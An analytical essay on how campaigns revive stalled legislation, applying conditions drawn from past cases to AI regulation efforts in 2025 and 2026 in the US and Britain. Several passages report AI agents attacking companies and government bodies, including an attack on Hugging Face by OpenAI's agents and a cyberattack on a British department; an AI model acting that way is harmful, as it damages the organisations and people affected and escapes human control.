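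Large arenas already employed security staff and could meet the new requirements fairly easily, but small music venues and village halls feared the expense. The government made a concession to opponents by raising the threshold from 100 people in the draft to 200 in the Act, which left the law's main purpose intact. Places expecting 200 to 799 people need simple procedures for evacuating or locking a building, and larger ones must also take steps to make an attack harder.

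Nobody has to comply with the Act yet. Ministers can choose the start date and have promised venues at least 24 months to prepare, so the duties will begin in April 2027 at the earliest, almost ten years after the bombing. The stated reason for the delay is that the Security Industry Authority, which licenses security guards, has to build a new inspection service, and organisations as small as parish churches have to learn what the law requires. But the delay resembles what Patashnik describes in American health reform, where people saw a law's costs several years before its main benefits. Venues that dislike the Act have two years to ask for exemptions or a later date.

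### Background checks after Sandy Hook

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Federal law required licensed gun dealers, but not private sellers, to check a buyer's criminal and mental health record. In polls, around 90% of Americans wanted checks on all buyers. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, both with good ratings from the National Rifle Association (NRA), wrote an amendment to extend the checks to sales at gun shows and over the internet.

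On 11 April 2013 the Senate voted 68 to 31 to begin debate on gun legislation. Six days later, 124 days after the shooting, the amendment received 54 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. The Democratic leader, Harry Reid, supported the amendment but voted no only to keep the right to bring it back.

The amendment met many of the theories' conditions. It had sponsors from both parties, and bereaved parents, mayors and police chiefs campaigned for it. But it was a weak match for the event. The gunman had used weapons that his mother had bought legally, and opponents pointed out that the amendment would not have stopped him. Kefauver's clause on effectiveness was open to the same objection, yet it passed unanimously. A poor match probably does more damage when a bill already has determined opponents looking for an argument.

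Fear of voters also worked against the amendment. Four Democrats, from Alaska, Arkansas, Montana and North Dakota, voted against it. They worried more about the gun owners in their states who would remember the vote at the next election than about the large majority who mildly favoured the checks. After the vote, Gallup found that 65% of Americans thought the Senate should have passed the measure, well below 90%. That September, Colorado voters removed two state senators who had supported new gun laws, including wider background checks.

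This case shows a limit of Culpepper's theory. The managers he studied depend on low public attention, so publicity weakens them. The NRA's strength came from members who followed the issue closely and voted on it, and publicity helped to mobilise them. The NRA also had practised responses to sudden attention. Birkland notes that it and its allies call it wrong to exploit a tragedy and warn against hasty decisions while they wait for interest to decline. One smaller gun-rights group endorsed the amendment but withdrew its support before the vote, so the gun-rights side did not stay divided.

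The Senate's rules also made a difference. A majority supported the amendment, and it would have passed in a chamber that decides by simple majority. Colorado and Connecticut did extend background checks in the weeks before the Senate vote, after the same shooting and with the same national press coverage.

### Which conditions matter most

| Condition | Drug law, 1962 | Martyn's Law, 2025 | Background checks, 2013 |
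|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable event | Yes for drug trials, no for proof of effectiveness | Yes | Weak link to the remedy |
| Ready text and sponsor | Yes | No draft until six years after the attack | Yes |
| Wide coalition | Broad public alarm, less organised campaigning | Yes | Yes |
| Electoral cost to inaction | Probably, with elections four weeks after signature | Modest, but support was safe | No, many senators faced more risk in acting |
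| Split within the industry | No clear split | Partial | No |
| Continued pressure | Yes, through the courts | Still being tested | The measure did not get that far |
| Time from publicity to law | 87 days | Nearly eight years | Failed after 124 days |

The political risk of inaction best separates the two successes from the failure. This risk need not be large. Few British voters can have chosen a party because of Martyn's Law, but no party stood to lose votes by supporting it. A campaign seems to succeed only if the politicians whose votes decide the matter expect more trouble from blocking the bill than from passing it. National polls do not measure this, because they count a person with a mild preference the same as one who will vote on that issue alone.

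A bill needs a text and a sponsor to pass, but having them ready beforehand mostly affects how quickly it passes. Kefauver's bill became law within three months, while Murray had to sustain attention for years as officials worked out what the duty should be.

A wide coalition was not enough in 2013, but it probably mattered most for Martyn's Law, which had to survive several changes of prime minister. A split within the industry helps but isn't necessary, since Congress passed the drug law without one after dropping the clauses on prices. A law can pass without continued pressure, but it may then achieve little.

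All three cases began with a disaster, so they cannot show whether a disaster is necessary. Testing that would require looking at stalled bills that passed without a disaster and at disasters that were not followed by a bill. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, and three cases can cover at most three of them. The cases also differ in country, decade and voting rules, any of which might explain the results better than the six conditions do.

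Testing the electoral condition requires evidence from before the vote that legislators feared the voters, for example candidates' promises or private polling in marginal seats. Inferring that fear from the fact that they passed the bill would make the condition impossible to disprove.

Whether a campaign appears to have failed also depends on when it is judged. In 2022, the campaign for Martyn's Law would have looked like a failure. The US campaign for tighter gun laws had also seemed beaten before June 2022, when Congress responded to shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas, by passing a law that included tougher checks on buyers under 21. It received 65 votes in the Senate, though it was much narrower than the polls of 2013 would have supported.

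### Answering alarm with a symbol

A government under pressure can avoid both the law and an open refusal by doing something visible and easy, then waiting for attention to fall. Edelman's idea that people may accept a symbol in place of protection explains why this can work, and Downs's cycle explains the timing. At the height of alarm, people want to see action soon, and a new task force or summit can be ready within days, while a statute takes months. Journalists can treat the announcement as the end of the story. It also divides the coalition, because less committed members can reasonably say that the government has responded and deserves a chance. The decisions about powers, money and dates come later, when few people are watching and the companies have regained their usual advantages.

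Even an Act of Parliament or Congress can be symbolic. DeLeo and colleagues note that many laws passed after disasters only send more money to existing programmes without examining whether those programmes work. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, the public debated guns, parenting and violent entertainment, but Birkland found that Congress settled on harsher penalties and more money for school security. He does not accuse Congress of cynicism, because the constitution, local control of schools and the gun lobby had ruled out most other responses. Funding security is an obvious choice for legislators who must act but have few options.

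Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested Downs's theory against the American government's record of creating and reorganising agencies, and found that this activity also peaked during or just after the peak of public concern. The government could have been trying to look busy or using its best chance to build something. Downs took the more hopeful view, observing that institutions founded in the excited stage usually outlive it and often do some good. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's war on poverty. Congress abolished the office's successor in 1981, but Head Start, a programme for young children that the office had launched, still exists.

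When ministers announce an inquiry, it is hard to tell whether it will delay a law or advance it. Governments have often used inquiries to postpone a decision until the public loses interest. The Manchester Arena inquiry helped advance the law because its independent chairman published specific findings about what the venue had done wrong, and the campaign was still active and could use them. An inquiry whose chairman reports privately to the minister, with no date for publication, would have given Murray much less to campaign with.

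## AI campaigns in 2025 and 2026 and their results

Campaigners on AI had their clearest success in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. They won that vote without an AI disaster to cite as evidence. Over the next 17 months, AI agents attacked companies and government bodies, and candidates across the United States campaigned against the AI industry, but neither Congress nor the British Parliament passed a law on frontier AI.

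### The moratorium on state AI laws

House Republicans added the ban to President Trump's tax and spending bill in May 2025, and the House passed the bill by a single vote. The ban would have barred states from enforcing most of their laws on AI models and automated decisions for ten years, without setting federal rules in their place. It was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Trump's technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

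Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it. But the Senate's Byrd Rule lets members strike anything from such a bill that has no real effect on the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition for receiving federal money.

| Version | Length | States affected |
|---|---|---|
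| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years | All |
| Senate committee text, 5 June | Ten years | Those that wanted a share of $500 million in new money for broadband and AI |
| Compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, late June | Five years | The same states, with exemptions for some laws |
| Bill after the vote of 1 July | No ban | None |

Opposition to the moratorium on state AI laws was unusually broad. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that more than 260 of the legislators signed one letter to Congress. According to Hendrix's *US Senate drops proposed moratorium on state AI laws in budget vote*, consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and religious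 organisations also opposed the moratorium. So did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Mike Davis, a conservative legal activist, who called it a gift to the technology giants. The industry was also divided, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against the moratorium in the New York Times.

Few of these opponents were campaigning for frontier safety. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and child-safety groups and artists were defending particular state laws. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who led the effort to remove the ban, cited robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as things states should be free to regulate.

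Cruz's solution to the Byrd Rule gave the campaign its best argument. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) describes how groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not just of the new $500 million. That warning might sway senators who had no opinion on AI but cared a great deal about rural internet access.

### How the compromise collapsed

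Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the ban's most prominent Republican critic. Tennessee, the centre of the country music industry, had passed a law in 2024 to stop people cloning singers' voices with AI. At the end of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, including laws on child safety and artists' likenesses.

Campaigners attacked the exemption at once. Critics said states would still have been unable to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. A company could have argued that almost any rule did this, so Tennessee might have lost the protections Blackburn had negotiated to save.

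Bannon and Davis spent the day urging listeners of Bannon's programme to call their senators. Davis told The Verge, in a story reposted by techyes, that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts. That is his own figure, and it averages only 90 contacts per senator. The two men also offered Blackburn support if she left the deal, and privately asked Trump's team to keep the president quiet about it. Cruz later claimed that Trump had supported the compromise, but Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about the ban.

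Blackburn withdrew from the deal that evening and joined Cantwell, the Democrat Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins to propose deleting the ban. The Senate agreed at about 4.30 am on 1 July, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against.

Opposition to the ban was much weaker than the vote margin suggests. A few hours earlier the ban had seemed likely to survive, and Cruz voted to delete his own proposal once he had lost. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it, only four Republicans were needed for a majority. The campaign therefore had to persuade only a handful of senators, and the other Republicans then had little reason to defend an unpopular measure in a recorded vote.

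The vote left existing state AI laws in place. *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, published in Reason, a magazine critical of such laws, counts nearly 100 of them in force and nearly 1,000 more proposed. California passed SB 53 that September. Under the Senate's version of the moratorium, it could still have done so by giving up federal money, but under the House's version it could not have enforced the law. Within months, campaigners had to defend their victory against an attempt to revive the moratorium through the defence bill and against Trump's order of December 2025.

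### Warnings from inside the companies

In July 2026, staff at AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same month, but the letter is very unlikely to have been its source because the June draft already contained the main safety duties.

New warnings in September had a more visible effect. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying AI companies were failing to act responsibly, and other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also warned publicly of the danger to human survival. Solender reports that these warnings "breathed new life" into bills that members of Congress had already written. Ted Lieu promoted his shutdown bill again, and Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan promoted theirs. Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses that would also work on a federal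 framework.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal gave a different reason for urgency in a letter asking for a vote on their testing bill. They argued that attacks by AI agents on public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about what such systems could do. The warnings and the attacks came too close together to separate their effects. Neither persuaded Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule a vote before the election.

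### Rival election funds

AI money funded both sides of the debate over regulation in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wanted light federal regulation, and its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen. Public First, launched a few months later to oppose it, wanted stricter rules. Both are networks built around super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

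NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg story, gives these results shortly after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

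Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Such races also inflated the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's committee. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Bores's primary was the most direct test of AI campaign spending. Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a seat in Manhattan in 2026. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculates from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost in June, even though Public First, which supported him, spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, which opposed him.

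That win hurt the industry's fundraising. Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. But a committee close to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points.

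Candidates the network backed did not always agree with it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed. Donations may still get lobbyists a meeting with him.

Public First helped elect two people who had already passed AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law on high-risk AI. Their election gives future federal bills experienced sponsors. But Public First was not a grassroots campaign. Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on the condition that the money not go to elections. Anthropic already publishes safety frameworks, so a law requiring them would cost it less than it would cost a rival that doesn't publish them. That interest doesn't make the rules bad, but the contest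 between the two funds was partly a contest between AI companies.

### What voters said in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that in NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% called them a "major" factor. Crowell & Moring and The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* report the same total of 56%, but both give the subject as "AI and data centers".

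If voters had to give one answer about both, the result doesn't show how many were thinking about electricity bills and how many about AI escaping human control. It also doesn't show how AI ranked against other issues, since a voter could call the economy, immigration and AI all major factors.

Other polls suggest that AI mattered to many voters in the election but did not decide it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important one. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted Republican. CBS News' *Exit polls show how Democrats won in the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) attributes the result mainly to the economy and voters' judgement of Trump.

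Before the election, politicians behaved as if data centres could lose them votes, which is better evidence that the issue mattered to voters than a winner's explanation afterwards. The Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that the subject was an "anchor" around the neck of Jon Husted, its candidate in Ohio. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data centre permits. Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, and Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on data centre construction.

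*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) names several other winners who campaigned against the industry. Because Democrats did well almost everywhere, these victories cannot show how many votes the issue won.

### More than forty local votes

The local ballots are a clearer measure because voters were deciding only on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* counts 41 measures in ten states and reports that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of large industrial projects. Other trackers include slightly different measures; Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*, for example, reports 43 successes out of 44.

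Residents started many of these campaigns. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions rather than from elected officials. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, more than 76% of voters approved an amendment to the city charter banning data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. After a company proposed a gas power station that would supply a data centre, residents filled public meetings and questioned officials, and lawyers at Conserve Ohio, a state campaign group, drafted the amendment. The organisers first heard that they needed 155 valid signatures, and submitted 301. Officials accepted 192, then told them that the charter required 212. The organisers collected 50 more with hours to spare. Officials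 accepted 37 of those, so the measure qualified by 17 signatures.

Eight other Ohio communities voted for measures based on Conserve Ohio's text. Local officials also had good reason to fear the voters. In Piqua, residents removed three city commissioners who had approved a data centre for Meta, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities*. Conserve Ohio hopes to put its 25-megawatt limit into the state constitution in 2027.

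### Data centres and frontier safety

These laws regulate data centres by limiting power demand, protecting farmland, requiring public consent or pausing construction for a period such as 180 days. They do not require developers to test models, report escapes or hire auditors. A company can also train its model in another town, and owners of existing data centres may profit because the laws make it harder for new competitors to build.

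The two concerns overlap in public opinion. The CBS poll found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good tend to oppose a local data centre. The Associated Press reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast. A national campaign for frontier safety therefore has many potential supporters, but a power station at the edge of town is a closer target, and people can decide on it themselves.

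Congress can also respond to concerns about electricity costs without addressing those about AI safety. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from data centres' costs. The frontier safety bills were still in committee. Edelman's work on symbols suggests a risk that a member who votes to protect electricity customers can truthfully claim to have acted on AI, and that voters who wanted safety rules may not notice the difference.

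Supporters of frontier safety had also organised by December. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members from both parties, which plans to write bills and brief Congress during AI incidents. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, asked for compulsory incident reports and a power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks.

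Irreplaceable, another new group, launched a campaign costing at least $1 million to stop all frontier AI development. It modeled the campaign on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give Congress time to write a good law. But a member of Congress who supports incident reporting may not support a complete halt, and the Associated Press found no agreement on which proposals could reach a final bill.

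### Campaigning in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a London non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, met politicians individually and had briefed more than 70 MPs and peers by May 2025. It asked them to sign a statement saying that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and that Britain should deliver the binding regulation it had promised. In December 2025 the Guardian reported that more than 100 had signed, including the former defence secretary Des Browne.

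That is a substantial achievement for a small group on a technical subject, and the support crossed party lines. But the supporters made up only about one in fifteen members of the two houses, and many were backbenchers or peers with no control over the government's timetable. The statement endorsed binding rules in general but did not specify who would enforce them or when they would apply.

PauseAI, a volunteer movement, protested outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. It then organised a letter, signed by 60 parliamentarians, accusing Google of breaking its safety promises when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The letter drew attention to the weakness of a voluntary commitment, but it had no legal effect.

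British voters broadly agreed with the campaigners. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans. Campaigners paid for that poll, and few people would oppose requiring proof of safety. However, an independent survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute also found support for AI laws. The share of people who said that laws would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72% in 2024–25.

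None of these figures measures how many people would change their vote over a frontier AI bill. British ministers saw no local referendums or election defeats among colleagues to suggest that delay was politically dangerous. The campaign also had no government bill to ask Parliament to pass. By November 2026, two parliamentary committees had also called for legislation, without success.

### What moved Andy Burnham

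Commentators mostly said that Prime Minister Burnham warned MPs in November 2026 because of the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, wrote that it had taken both to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

That explanation fits the timing and tone of his statement, but part of the policy was older. Breese reports that about two months earlier Burnham had told the Labour conference he would use Britain's G20 presidency to put AI "centre stage" and work towards a global code. Neither the attack nor the letter can have caused that promise. By then he had other reasons to act, including reports of AI agents attacking government bodies abroad, Coxon's resignation and growing calls for legislation.

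The late November events better explain Burnham's more urgent tone and his decision to take personal charge. AISI was well placed to persuade him from inside government, and an attack on the department that pays benefits and pensions made a distant danger a problem for his ministers. Burnham also had direct contact with company leaders, having spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind around the same time.

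What campaigners contributed is harder to establish. Their briefings may have made MPs more likely to ask about an AI bill, and the press attention that followed may have worried Downing Street. Andrew McDonald of Politico thought the prime minister's office felt it had to show it had a grip on the issue. But MPs had good reason to ask anyway, since Labour had put the promise in its manifesto. Unless officials' emails or meeting records show otherwise, the most likely account is that the summer's incidents put AI on Burnham's agenda, the attack and letter made it urgent, and campaigners helped but mattered less.

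Campaigners also did not get what they had asked for. ControlAI's statement called for binding national rules, but Burnham put the Manchester Compact first.

### Whether incidents did the work

Burnham's case supports a broader objection to giving campaigners much credit. Politicians ignored years of briefings and petitions, then acted when AI agents attacked real organisations and the people building the systems said they were frightened. On this view, Congress and Burnham would have done much the same without any campaign groups.

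New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, opponents of the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws won in July, and California passed SB 53 in September. The incidents of summer 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, cannot have caused any of these decisions, which all came about a year earlier.

Organised groups also supplied bill text that politicians could use. Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project formally sponsored SB 53, which in California means proposing a bill and helping its author prepare it. Congress could then use SB 53 as a working model for the FRONTIER Act when the issue drew attention. This fits Solender's account of September 2026, in which warnings revived existing bills instead of producing new ones.

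This reply explains the content of the American bills better than their timing, and it does not cover every case. Hawley and Blumenthal had written their testing bill a year before the attacks, but that alone does not show that a campaign group gave them the text. In Britain, nobody outside government supplied a bill that ministers were willing to adopt.

Companies and campaigners also overlapped more than the objection assumes. Amodei, a company executive, opposed the moratorium and donated to Public First. Employees warned about their own employers, and at OpenAI they helped stop a donation to the other side. Company leaders asked governments for supervision that autumn, but the Associated Press noted it was unclear how much they would accept.

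### Blocking a law and passing one

The six conditions for reviving a stalled law help explain why some campaigns did better than others. The moratorium campaign is a reverse case because it tried to stop a bill.

| Condition | Moratorium, 2025 | Local data centre limits, 2026 | Federal frontier law, 2026 | British AI bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable event | No | Yes, projects and power bills nearby | Yes, from July | Yes, from the summer |
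| Ready text and sponsor | Yes, a simple deletion | Yes, often a shared model text | Yes, but rival bills | No government text |
| Wide coalition | Yes | Yes | Growing, but divided over pre-emption | Cross-party, but mostly specialists |
| Electoral cost | Some, among Republicans | High for local officials | Unclear, since voters focused on data centres | Little sign |
| Split in industry | Yes | No clear split | Yes | Some |
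| Continued pressure | Yes, against the next attempt | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Result | Blocked | Passed almost everywhere | Not passed | Not introduced |

Opponents of the moratorium found it much easier to agree, because Bannon, Cantwell, children's groups and Republican governors could all oppose it without agreeing on any rule for AI. Supporters of a frontier law have to settle its threshold, enforcer, penalties and effect on state laws, and they lose allies with each choice, as the FRONTIER Act's sponsors did over state laws.

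The moratorium was an unusually good target for opponents. It would have taken power from state officials, who have staff, legal authority and access to Congress, and it was attached to a budget bill that could pass only if few Republicans voted against it. Its defeat is therefore weak evidence that AI safety groups could stop a bill on their own.

Campaigns have passed laws where fewer people could block them. Local voters approved limits on data centres without having to persuade a committee chair, a governor or a second chamber. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws through ordinary legislatures, but California's governor vetoed the strongest version and New York's governor insisted on a weaker one. The results therefore depend at least as much on how many people can block a law as on the strength of the campaign.

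From January 2027, the Senate's 60-vote threshold will favour the opponents of federal regulation. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With those minimums, a frontier bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it and every member voted, its supporters would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override the veto. Jesse Hunt, spokesman for Leading the Future, has already pointed out the need for 60 votes in the Senate. His network can keep federal law as it is without winning the public argument, because 41 senators can block a bill and the president can veto it.
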